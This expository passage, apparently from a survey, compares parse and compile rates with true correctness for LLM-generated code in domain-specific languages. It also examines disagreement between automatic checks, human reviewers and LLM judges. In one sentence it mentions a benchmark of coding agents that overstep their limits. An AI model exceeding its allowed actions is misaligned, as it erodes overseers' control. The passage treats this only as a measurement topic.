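Planetarium's test needs a reference that uses the same domain file. If the model has to write the domain file too, it can choose its own predicates, and two correct answers may share no facts. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth et al., 2026) avoids this comparison by testing the plan instead of the files. A language model agent writes the domain and problem files from a short description, and a planner produces a plan from them. The evaluation then runs the plan step by step in a simulator the agent never had access to. The plan succeeds if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

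With Gemma 4 31B as the agent's model, 98 of 106 outputs had valid syntax, 96 led to a plan, and 65 of these plans worked in the simulator. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, all 106 outputs had valid syntax, 104 led to a plan, and 95 of these plans worked.

In one of the four test domains, a robot sorts coloured rings on pegs. Many generated files allowed the robot to take a ring from underneath another, which the description does not explicitly forbid. The planner used this move, and the plan failed in the simulator. The agent normally has a second model review each plan for such violations. Without the reviewer, 103 of DeepSeek's 106 outputs were still valid and 101 were solvable, but only 73 plans worked.

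Laule and colleagues also tested the evaluation itself. The generated plans use the model's own action names and arguments, so another language model has to translate them into the simulator's format. The researchers ran this translation on plans from the reference files, which should all succeed, and 98.1% did. The procedure therefore rejects about 2% of the correct plans from the reference files. This kind of check is easy to run wherever known correct answers exist, and it would also have revealed the faulty test for the late fee.

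A plan that works in the simulator confirms that the files are adequate for one problem, much as a unit test covers one input. If a generated domain file omits a rule that the plan obeys anyway, the simulation cannot expose the omission. Laule and colleagues accordingly claim only that the plans work, not that the files are equivalent to the originals.

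## Measured gaps between parse rates and correctness rates

In Planetarium, far more outputs parse than match the request. In 2026, several groups tested outputs in other languages with both a lenient check and a strict one. Dividing the strict pass rate by the lenient one (c/p) gives the chance that an output accepted by the lenient check is correct. This chance ranges from about one in five to nearly nine in ten in the studies below, which differ in their languages, their models and what their checks require.

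### Eighteen languages, two checks each

For DSL-Bench, which came out in November 2026, Zhou and colleagues started from 13,045 papers on domain-specific languages, grouped them into 18 fields of application and picked one language for each field. Seven models wrote one program per task, with no examples in the prompt. Each language has a syntax check and a semantic check, and a selection shows how much these vary:

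| Language | Used for | Syntax check | Semantic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | Molecules | Parser | Same molecule as the reference |
| Vega-Lite | Charts | JSON parser and schema | Structural checks of the chart's intent |
| Dafny | Programs with proofs | Name and type resolution | Verifier proves the program |
| Terraform | Cloud infrastructure | Terraform's own validation and planning | Policy checks for the task |
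| Verilog-A | Analog circuits | Compiler | Circuit simulation |
| Nextflow | Data pipelines in biology | Stub run | Checks of modules, data flow and control structure |
| Cypher | Graph databases | Query runs on a live database | Same results as the reference query |

To pass the syntax check, a Nextflow pipeline has to complete a stub run, in which placeholders replace the real work of each step. When a syntax check compiles or runs the code, it rejects some programs that a plain parser would accept, so the gap between parse rates and correctness rates is probably larger than reported.

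The semantic checks differ in strength too. Zhou and colleagues class them as fully executable in 11 of the 18 languages. In several of the other languages, the checks inspect the structure of the output and may fail a chart that presents the right data in an unexpected way.

Averaged over the 126 pairs of language and model, 31.37% of the programs passed the syntax check and 11.64% passed the semantic check, so about 37% of the syntactically valid programs were correct. This average describes a typical language because it gives every pair equal weight. The 25 tasks in UFL, a notation for equations in physical simulation, count as much as the far larger set in Solidity, a language for smart contracts. When Zhou and colleagues weighted every task equally, the two rates were 33.13% and 8.10%, and the share of syntactically valid programs that were correct fell to 24%. These figures describe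 a typical task in the collection, whose make-up depends heavily on which datasets already existed.

On average, the models solved 47.14% of the tasks in GDScript, a video game scripting language, and 42.40% in Verilog, but none in Nextflow, UFL or the quantum circuit language OpenQASM 3. Nearly all the UFL and OpenQASM programs failed the syntax check, while many Nextflow programs passed it but were semantically incorrect. A syntax check alone would have revealed the models' failures in UFL and OpenQASM but not in Nextflow. GDScript's lead is uncertain because, with only 30 tasks, each one changes a model's rate by more than three percentage points.

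Verilog and Verilog-A look much alike, with the same module declarations, port lists and closing `endmodule`. But Verilog describes digital circuits, whose signals switch between fixed levels, while Verilog-A describes analog circuits, whose voltages and currents vary continuously and must obey physical laws. The seven models averaged about 5% on Verilog-A, and four solved none of its 36 tasks. Zhou and colleagues call this effect "syntactic deception".

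Behavior Tree XML, a notation for controlling robots, uses ordinary XML syntax and needs little special vocabulary, but the models' semantic pass rate on it was 0.73%. The meaning of a program depends on how its nodes are combined. A sequence node runs its children in order and stops when one fails, while a fallback node tries them in order and stops when one succeeds. Suppose a robot should leave by the door or, if the door is locked, by the window. If the program uses a sequence node instead of a fallback node, the file is still valid, but the robot gives up at a locked door and, after using an open one, goes on to try the window.

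Zhou and colleagues estimate that the choice of language accounts for 77% of the variation in semantic pass rates and the choice of model for 8%. The second estimate depends on which models they chose, and they left out the closed frontier models, citing cost and reproducibility. Their strongest model, DeepSeek-v3.2, averaged 18% across the languages, and the weakest, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 5%. The best models of November 2026 would surely score higher, and including them might make the choice of model account for more of the variation.

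### Simulation scripts in four stages

Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, followed 240 input scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used program that simulates the motion of atoms, through four stages. Eight models each wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. One task simulates an aluminium crystal settling at room temperature and pressure, and another simulates a nickel crystal being heated from 300 to 2,500 kelvin. The hardest simulates a niobium projectile crossing a 1.5-nanometre gap and hitting a niobium target at 2 kilometres per second.

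The pipeline first normalises the script by removing comments, expanding loops and replacing variables with their values. A parser then checks the result against a grammar that covers part of the LAMMPS language. LAMMPS runs the script for ten time steps. If this run fails, the pipeline replaces the script's model of the forces between atoms with an empty one and tries again, which tests whether the force model alone caused the failure. Finally, experts compare the script with a checklist of physical conditions, such as the crystal's dimensions, the temperature and the heating rate.

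Of the 150 scripts by models from before 2026, 74% parsed, 32% ran at the first attempt and 27.3% were fully correct. Of the 90 scripts by models from 2026, 91% parsed, 55% ran and 46% were correct. Experts scored the older scripts for correctness by hand, but the newer ones were scored only by an automated checklist. Holbrook and colleagues warn that automated checking cannot reliably handle the many ways a script can be right or wrong. The table gives the counts out of 30 scripts per model, with asterisks marking the automated scores.

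| Model | Parsed | Ran at first attempt | Correct | Correct, given that it parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23 | 8 | 7 | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 29% |
| o3 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 29 | 10 | 9 | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 | 8 | 7* | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 | 24 | 20* | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 18 | 14* | 50% |

Parse rate is a poor way to rank these models. Claude Opus 4's scripts parsed 97% of the time and GPT-5's only 60%, yet experts judged 30% of Claude Opus 4's scripts correct and 33% of GPT-5's. That difference of one script in thirty is no evidence that GPT-5 is better at the tasks, but an evaluator using only the parser would have seen a 37-point lead for Claude Opus 4.

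The number of correct scripts also depends on how evaluators count near misses. All ten of Claude Opus 4's nickel scripts failed at first because of the force model, but eight were otherwise correct. LAMMPS has several closely related formats for the same kind of force model, and the request did not name one because a specialist would know which to use. If an evaluator forgives this error, Claude Opus 4 has 17 correct scripts and GPT-5 has 13.

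A successful run was much better evidence of correctness than a successful parse. Among the older models' scripts, 37% of those that parsed were correct, compared with 85% of those that ran at the first attempt. One reason for the difference is that the parser does not check the order of commands. GPT-5.4, for example, often placed a command before the definition of the simulation box. On the niobium task, however, only one of the eleven scripts that ran at the first attempt was correct.

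Another niobium script passed every automated stage despite a serious error. In a small follow-up trial, Holbrook and colleagues packaged the normaliser, the parser and the short LAMMPS run as a tool that a model can call while it writes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote one script per task with this tool, and an expert judged five of the six scripts correct. In the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had multiplied by the lattice spacing once too often, which made the box 3.3 times too large in each direction and about 36 times too large in volume. To notice the error, someone would have had to look at a picture of the system or examine its thermodynamic output.

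### Specifications in TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing concurrent and distributed systems precisely enough to check them by machine. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (June 2026), Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues gave models the English comments from 26 published specifications and had them write the TLA+. The SANY parser checked the syntax. The TLC model checker then searched every reachable state of a small version of the system for violations of the stated properties.

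The main experiment covered 25 open-weight models and four ways of prompting. Its summary figures, up to 26.6% of outputs syntactically valid and 8.6% passing the TLC model checker, come from different prompts. With a few-shot prompt, which contains three worked examples, 173 of 650 outputs parsed (26.6%) and none passed TLC. With a progressive prompt, which adds guidance on each part of a specification, 162 parsed (24.9%) and 56 passed (8.6%), so about 35% of the outputs that parsed also passed.

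The zeros for the few-shot prompt and the two remaining prompts are hardly evidence about the models, because Bisharat and colleagues trace nearly all of these failures to their own test setup, including modules that TLC could not find and conflicts over the directory where it stores states. The model checker can also be too lenient, because it only checks that the described system has the properties listed for it. A specification that leaves out a step or states a weak property can pass while describing the wrong system.

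The parse rate misranked models here too. With the progressive prompt, Llama 3.3 70B's output parsed on 18 of the 26 tasks and passed TLC on none, while the much smaller DeepSeek-R1 8B's parsed on 15 and passed on 14. Bisharat and colleagues also tried five closed models, using only the few-shot prompt. GPT-5's output parsed on all 26 tasks and passed on 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's parsed on 24 and passed on 3. If the faults in the setup also affected these runs, the true pass rates are higher.

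Some outputs failed to parse for reasons that have little to do with understanding TLA+. Models wrote the mathematical sign ∈ where the parser requires `\in`, ended lines with semicolons as in C, or left their reasoning in the file. Code fences caused 28 of the 477 parse failures under the few-shot prompt. The evaluation script stripped Markdown for only one of the four prompts. If all 28 files were otherwise valid, stripping the fences would have raised the few-shot parse rate from 26.6% to 30.9%. With the progressive prompt, more than 243 files lacked the line of equals signs that must close a module.

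### Music programs that run and miss the request

A request for music often contains exact demands, even though nobody can prove that a tune is good. *Executable but Wrong* (Ding, August 2026) introduces StruSpec, a checker for Strudel, a language for writing music in the browser. StruSpec checks whether the code meets the request's demands for tempo, note positions on a time grid, pitch range and number of notes.

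One request is for a kick drum on every quarter of a repeating cycle. A model's program might contain `s("bd*4").late(1/8)`, which produces four evenly spaced kicks and then delays each by an eighth of a cycle. The program compiles and plays, but every kick falls halfway between the quarters. StruSpec detects the error by listing each note with its exact starting time as a fraction. To check that the list is correct, Ding wrote a second implementation of the language's timing rules and compared it with the official one on 100,000 generated programs. The two agreed on all but one, which exceeded its computing budget.

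For the main measurement, Ding gave 200 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6-terra, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered every request five times, for a total of 4,000 outputs. Half the requests came from controlled templates and half from human contributors.

| Stage | Outputs | Share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed | 3,674 | 91.85% |
| Compiled | 3,241 | 81.03% |
| Produced a complete list of notes | 2,561 | 64.03% |
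| Met every hard constraint | 639 | 15.98% |

Of the programs that compiled, 20% were counted as meeting every constraint. Two features of the design lower this figure. StruSpec accepts only a restricted part of Strudel, so some of the 680 programs that compiled but did not yield a complete list may have been correct. In addition, 969 of the 970 complete lists for the contributors' requests violated a constraint, which Ding attributes to the larger number of demands in each request and to an interface that required exact track names. For the template requests, about 40% of the complete lists met every constraint, which is probably a fairer estimate of how well the models follow clear instructions.

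### Measurements from the autumn of 2026

Some gaps are much smaller. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark called CycleBench and reported results from eight models accessed in September. Its 301 tasks are in Structured Text, a language for the controllers that run industrial machinery. These controllers repeat a short cycle, called a scan, in which they read inputs, compute and update outputs. The evaluation runs each generated program next to a reference program and compares all their outputs after every scan.

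When the models answered directly, 84.93% of the programs compiled and 74.63% matched the reference throughout, so about 88% of the programs that compiled were correct. GPT-5.5's programs compiled on 96.68% of the tasks and matched the reference on 84.39%.

These rates depend on how strictly outputs are compared. In one task, a four-bit register has to shift each bit one place per step. GPT-4o's program updated the first bit before copying its old value, so the new value spread to all four bits in a single step. A later reset cleared the register, so the final outputs matched the reference. Among 157 programs that ran to the end but behaved incorrectly, written by five of the models, comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98.

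In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) tested models on FORM, a language that particle physicists use to process very long algebraic expressions. On a set of 100 instructions, no frontier model in the study wrote a valid program without documentation, so Chargeishvili gave the models the opening pages of a syntax guide. On 44 tasks from a tutorial, GLM-5.3 then wrote 24 programs that ran and GLM-5.2 wrote 14, but only eight of GLM-5.3's programs gave the right result, compared with nine of GLM-5.2's. A result counted as right if subtracting it from the reference in FORM left zero, so any algebraic rearrangement of the reference was accepted.

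*How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (November 2026) tests how well models write rules for the tool that inspects Android code. Kimi K2.7 Code's rules compiled on the first attempt 24.6% of the time and passed the tests 13.3% of the time. Rules from Claude and Gemini models compiled 55% to 63% of the time. When the models had no examples to follow, 53% of compile failures came from references to interfaces that do not exist or misuse of those that do.

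The Lean experiment in the section on static checks remains the most useful evidence on the strongest models of the autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. DSL-Bench did not include such models, and the LAMMPS, TLA+ and StruSpec studies used earlier ones.

### The studies side by side

The last column divides the share of correct outputs by the share that the lenient check accepted. The table also includes a result from *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (August 2026), which reported that 78.05% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications for the proof assistant Rocq were syntactically correct and 28.05% passed the later semantic stages.

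| Study | Date | Lenient check | Accepted | Correct | Chance that an accepted output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 18 languages, equal weight per pair | November 2026 | Parser, compiler or run | 31.37% | 11.64% | 37% |
| The same, equal weight per task | November 2026 | Parser, compiler or run | 33.13% | 8.10% | 24% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, LAMMPS, models from before 2026 | 2026 | Parser | 74% | 27.3% | 37% |
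| The same, models from 2026, automated scoring | 2026 | Parser | 91% | 46% | 50% |
| Bisharat and colleagues, TLA+, open models, progressive prompt | June 2026 | Parser | 24.9% | 8.6% | 35% |
| The same, GPT-5, few-shot prompt | June 2026 | Parser | 100% | 26.9% | 27% |
| Ding, Strudel | August 2026 | Compiler | 81.03% | 15.98% | 20% |
| *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | August 2026 | Syntax check | 78.05% | 28.05% | 36% |
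| Chargeishvili, FORM tutorial tasks, GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Program runs | 54.5% | 19.5% | 33% |
| The same, GLM-5.2 | September 2026 | Program runs | 31.8% | 22.0% | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues, Structured Text, direct answers | October 2026 | Compiler | 84.93% | 74.63% | 88% |
| *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Kimi K2.7 Code | November 2026 | Compiler | 24.6% | 13.3% | 54% |

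For FORM, the probabilities come from program counts because three of the 44 tasks have no result that the strict test can compare.

Many papers report the gap as a difference in percentage points, which can mislead when few outputs pass the lenient check. The gap is 11.3 points for the Android models and 10.3 points for the Structured Text models, but only about half of the Android programs that compile are correct, compared with almost nine in ten for Structured Text.

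### What widens the gap

One cause of the gap is that correct programs can depend on knowledge the grammar does not contain. Zhou and colleagues scored each language for how much specialised vocabulary and how many local names its programs use, and this score had a correlation of −0.508 with the semantic pass rate. The estimate is loose because it covers only 18 languages, and its 95% interval runs from −0.770 to almost zero. In the LAMMPS scripts, models often missed the unit convention and set the projectile's speed to 2000, as if the unit were metres per second. Those scripts use ångströms per picosecond, so the correct value is 20. The parser accepts any number there, even though 2000 would make the projectile fly a hundred times too fast.

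Another cause is the number of parts that have to agree. In the LAMMPS study, 76% of the scripts that parsed were correct on the aluminium task, 33% on the nickel task and 2% on the niobium task. In the niobium task, sizes, units, boundaries and the order of commands all depend on one another. On CycleBench, the share of parsed programs that were correct fell from 96% for tasks whose reference program has at most 20 lines to 67% for those with more than 80.

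Models also make errors by using syntax from older versions of a language. SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems, has a different textual syntax from its predecessor, and models often wrote fragments in the old style. They made the same mistake with OpenQASM 3. These errors lower the correctness rate, but they widen the gap between the two rates only if the new tools still accept the old construct. Otherwise the program also fails the syntax check, and both rates fall.

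Underspecified benchmark tasks can account for part of a measured gap. On the 100 FORM instructions, 83.0% of the programs written by Chargeishvili's fine-tuned model ran, but on the 89 tasks with a checkable answer, only 18.0% of its results matched the reference. A manual audit found that many instructions did not determine the answer. In one task, the reference multiplies the result by a symbol that does not appear in the instruction. A sensible answer to such a task was still marked wrong.

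### What narrows it

Returning compiler errors to a model so it can repair its code mostly raises the compile rate, not the correctness rate. On CycleBench, one method that did this increased the compile rate from 84.93% to 90.53%, while the share of correct programs stayed at about 74%. Compiler errors identify what stops a program from building, which may be unrelated to the task.

Documentation helps when a model lacks knowledge of a language. On five difficult languages in DSL-Bench, Zhou and colleagues retrieved relevant documentation and examples, then had the model write a program and repair it using the evaluator's feedback. The syntax pass rate rose by 34.34 percentage points and the semantic pass rate by 16.29, so the gap between them widened by about 18 points. Users without such an evaluator should expect smaller gains.

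Feedback about meaning has a clearer effect on correctness. Ding asked GLM-5.2 to repair 600 failing music programs. It repaired 5.17% when given a general message that the program had failed, and 16.00% when the message identified the violated requirement, the offending note and the line responsible. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 4.33% to 19.17%.

Chen and colleagues' system generates five candidate programs, repairs those that do not compile, and picks one using tests that the same model wrote before seeing any code. This raised the share of correct programs from 74.63% to 83.31%. The compile rate rose by a similar proportion, to 94.89%, so the share of compiled programs that were correct was still 88%.

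Stating the demands more formally in advance did not help in Ding's experiment. The four models answered template requests either as written or with the demands repeated in a structured list. The share of programs that met every demand at the first attempt was 23.17% without the list and 18.67% with it. Ding suggests that the models had to reconcile two versions of one request, but notes that the experiment does not establish this.

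## Why automatic and manual evaluation disagree

Parse rates and correctness rates differ mostly because they come from two automatic checks, one stricter than the other. People who read the same code often disagree with the results of both checks. They may reject code that a check passes or accept code that it fails.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Program accepts | Agreement | The code answers a different request, misuses the domain model, fails on inputs that no test covers, or is too poorly written to keep |
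| Program rejects | The code has a trivial slip or code fences around it, gives an equivalent answer in another form, depends on a solver whose results vary, or lacks a detail that the tests require and the request omits | Agreement |

Most of these disagreements occur in the library examples. A check for crashes accepts output 4 and the Cypher query on `LOANED`, but the librarian would reject both. Conversely, a reader may notice the missing bracket in output 1, mentally supply it and judge the query correct.

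Calling these cases false acceptances and false rejections assumes that the person is right. That is usually reasonable, but people make mistakes too.

### Short snippets in assembly and Python

The kind of disagreement depends largely on the automatic check used. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) compared 23 automatic metrics with human judgement of the same code. The team trained two models to translate English descriptions into short snippets of assembly and Python for security testing. Several of the researchers independently judged whether each snippet did what its description asked, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

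| | Assembly | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 53% | 59% |
| Compiled | 87% | 91% |
| Identical to the reference answer | 41% | 27% |
| Share of wrong snippets that compiled | 72% | 79% |
| Share of correct snippets that differed from the reference | 21% | 57% |

Every correct snippet compiled, but so did about three quarters of the wrong ones. Exact comparison with the reference accepted no wrong snippets but rejected many correct ones, especially in Python, which offers more ways to write the same thing.

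Most of the other metrics measure how closely a snippet resembles the reference. ROUGE-2, for example, counts the pairs of adjacent words that two texts share. Its average on the assembly snippets was 0.53, the same as the share that people judged correct, but this is a coincidence. Correct snippets averaged 0.74 instead of 1 and wrong ones 0.28 instead of 0, and these errors cancelled out.

Similarity scores can also be badly misleading for a single snippet. In one example, a Python condition differs from the reference by one character and tests for the opposite, yet it scores 0.94 on a measure that counts character edits. A correct comparison of two strings, written differently from the reference, scores 0.47.

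Four of the same researchers then helped to build ACCA, a tool that compares the effects of code instead of its text. *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues, 2023) describes how it uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. For example, if the register EAX starts with an unknown value x, it holds x + 1 after the instruction `inc eax`. ACCA runs the generated snippet and the reference this way, and accepts the snippet if the registers, the processor's flags and the stack end up the same on every path through the code.

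Three people with expertise in assembly and security judged 2,950 snippets from five models by hand, and ACCA's verdicts matched theirs on 93%. ACCA accepted 65% of the snippets on average, while the people accepted 71%. In about 99% of the mismatches, the people accepted a snippet that ACCA rejected.

One request was to push zero onto the stack. The reference cleared EDX and pushed it, while the generated code cleared EAX and pushed that. The stack ends up the same but the registers differ, so ACCA rejected a correct answer. Another request was to save the contents of EAX in ESI. The generated code swapped the two registers, which puts the right value in ESI but overwrites EAX. The human evaluators accepted this, but the request did not specify whether the rest of the program still needs the old value of EAX. If it does, the code is wrong.

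Cotroneo and colleagues attribute some mismatches to details that human evaluators overlook. For example, `inc eax` and `add eax, 1` both add one to the register, but only `add` changes the carry flag, which a later instruction may read.

The rare false acceptances had a different cause. In one, the request was to decrement the counter register and jump back to a label if the counter was not zero. The generated code always jumped, but ACCA accepted it because the counter was not zero after the decrement in the case it examined.

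### Agreement beyond chance

Tang, Leong and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Conversion of Static to Dynamic Scheduler via Natural Language*, found more false acceptances than false rejections. They gave GPT-4 a working program that assigns shifts or hours to workers and a request to add a rule, such as a nurse being unavailable on certain days. The test set had 70 such requests, many of them paraphrases of one another. The automatic check ran the generated program and a correct one and compared the resulting schedules. If the solver could not prove that both schedules were optimal, the check compared the ranges in which the best value had to lie and counted a match if they overlapped by at least half.

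The researchers then read the code. Their totals give these counts:

| | Right according to the researchers | Wrong according to the researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic match | 53 | 10 | 63 |
| No automatic match | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 55 | 15 | 70 |

In one false acceptance, the rule was that worker A must work at least as many total hours as worker B, but the generated code required A to work every hour that B worked. In another, GPT-4 added no code and the check still reported a match, presumably because the old schedule already satisfied the new rule. In both false rejections the rules were correct, but the solver ran on several threads with a time limit, so even two runs of the same program could stop at different schedules.

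The program and the researchers agreed on 58 of the 70 cases, or 83%. This sounds high, but both accepted most of the outputs, and two judges who do so will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement expected by chance, then

```
κ  = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po = (53 + 5) / 70                     = 0.829
Pe = (63/70)(55/70) + (7/70)(15/70)    = 0.729
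κ  = (0.829 − 0.729) / (1 − 0.729)     = 0.37
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The same calculation with ACCA's average rates gives a kappa of about 0.84. Raw agreement differs by only ten percentage points between the two studies, but ACCA's verdicts are far more informative than the scheduling check's.

Kappa can also be low for a good judge when one verdict is very rare. Suppose two judges each flag two programs out of 100 as harmful, but not the same two. They agree on 96 programs, yet kappa is slightly negative, because judges who each flagged two programs at random would also agree on about 96. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, reports near-zero and negative kappas for violations that seldom occur. Evaluators should therefore publish all four counts, so that readers can calculate any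 of these measures.

### Tests that fit only one fix

Two OpenAI audits measured how often tests from real projects require details that the request omits. The first covered part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch, or set of code changes, to solve the problem. The tests come from the change that the project's developers made.

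OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.

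Tests can reject code that does what the problem description asks, because they sometimes check for details it omits. One problem asks for a change that lets a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another problem, the tests cover three faults that the developers fixed at once, but the description mentions only one.

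The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests are more likely. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents then examined in depth. A researcher who reviewed the agents' findings classed 200 as broken, while five engineers per task, working in parallel, classed 249 as broken. The engineers blamed tests that cover too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

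Some of these flaws lower a model's score and others raise it. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, but only roughly 70% of the tasks are sound, so models must have passed some of the broken ones.

Models may also pass overly strict tests by remembering the original fix. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly mentioned in the problem description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had appeared in a particular version of the software. A model without that memory could write an equally good patch and fail.

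### Incomplete repairs

Expert review of security patches shows the opposite error, in which tests accept a faulty patch. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to find and repair deliberate vulnerabilities in 353 small software projects built by AI agents. Hidden tests check that the software still works and that certain attacks now fail, but a patch can block those attacks and still leave another route open.

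Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna rate one patch per task from 0 to 100 in two separate calls. Both calls included the correct patch and the test results. If the ratings differed by more than 20 points, a security expert decided whether the repair was complete. This happened for 41 of the 353 patches, and the experts found 29 of them incomplete.

Of 100 patches that had passed every test, experts judged eight incomplete. The true number may be higher. The paper describes experts reviewing a patch only when its two ratings disagreed, so they probably did not read all 100. Both ratings come from the same model, which may miss the same flaw twice.

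### Working code that maintainers refuse

A reviewer can also reject code that does exactly what the request asked, because acceptability depends on length, style and the project's conventions as well as correctness. Two reviewers who agree on what a patch does may still disagree about whether to accept it.

A March 2026 study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, measured the acceptability of AI-written patches. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They decided whether to merge each one as they would in their normal work, except that they ignored missing tests.

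Reviewers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected. Some patches were incorrect, because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others only had poor code quality. According to METR, Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures had shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality alone. This shift would greatly raise the test pass rate but barely change the merge rate.

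On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the pass rate of the automatic tests. METR's main result is a gap of 24.2 points, which adjusts for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR measured this noise by having the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, of which they accepted only 68%. It divides each merge rate by this baseline, so a model with a raw merge rate of 34% gets a score of 34/68, or 50%. The tests accept all the human patches, so the test pass rate needs no adjustment.

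The two gaps are enough to recover the average rates. Let g be the test pass rate and m the raw merge rate, both in percent:

```
g − m = 34.9    and    g − m/0.68 = 24.2
m = (34.9 − 24.2) / (1/0.68 − 1) = 22.7
g = 22.7 + 34.9 = 57.6
```

The maintainers therefore merged about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. Dividing by the baseline also corrects only for good patches that maintainers reject, so if they sometimes merge bad ones, the adjusted merge rate is too high.

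The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so part of the variation may reflect one person's standards. The models also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. All five models are now old, and the gap for current models could be quite different.

METR found little sign of valid patches failing the tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid one for only one problem. This need not contradict OpenAI's audit, in which engineers judged whether the tests could reject a valid solution. METR's maintainers judged whether particular rejected patches were valid, and a patch that fails an unfair test may still be wrong. METR's sample was also small and not random, and OpenAI had chosen problems that a model often failed.

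### Errors in the human verdict

If experienced maintainers reject a third of the patches that their own projects once merged, a single human verdict is an imperfect reference. Evaluators can make human verdicts more reliable in two main ways.

Blinding means withholding information that might influence the reviewer. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, but they could still guess, since they might recognise a change that was already part of their project. They also knew that the patches had passed an automatic grader, because they had no tests to run themselves, and this may have made them more lenient. When a program's verdicts are compared with a person's, the person should not know the program's verdict either.

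Adjudication means settling cases on which reviewers disagree, either by discussion or by asking another expert. The assembly studies used discussion. Cotroneo and colleagues report 100% agreement among their three evaluators, but that figure describes the verdicts after the evaluators had resolved their differences. It doesn't show how often the three would have agreed when working alone, which someone relying on a single reviewer needs to know.

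Rechecking only the cases where a program and a person disagree inflates the program's score, because every corrected human mistake raises it while mistakes they share go unnoticed. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoided this by rechecking all its labels. It used a stronger set of tests to label 90 AI-written patches for the web framework Django as right or wrong, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The recheck changed 11 labels. Eight patches went from wrong to right, seven of them because the failing test checked a detail that the problem description did not specify. Three went from right to wrong because they failed on inputs that no test covered.

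People disagree far more about quality than about behaviour. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings of code summaries, commit messages (developers' notes on a change) and the readability of Java code. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for several raters and graded scales. Alpha was 0.75 for how completely a summary describes the code, but 0.23 for readability, which nine students rated from 1 to 5.

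Evaluators usually take the median of human ratings and treat it as the correct rating. He et al. argue that for subjective criteria a single correct rating may not exist. A median of 3 can mean that everyone found the code mediocre or that half the raters liked it and half did not.

### Language models as judges

Because human review is slow and expensive, many evaluators now ask a language model to judge the code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight models as judges on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, some written by people and some by the models. They gave the judges the description and the code, but no reference answer, and compared the judges' verdicts with test results.

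They first excluded 59 of the 460 problems because the benchmark's own solution failed the tests, and another 27 because a function that was empty or returned only a fixed value passed them.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. In Java, it accepted 72% of the correct methods but also half of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted only 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. In a sample of the misjudgements, the researchers found that the models had rejected some correct functions for being inefficient, even though the prompt was only about correctness.

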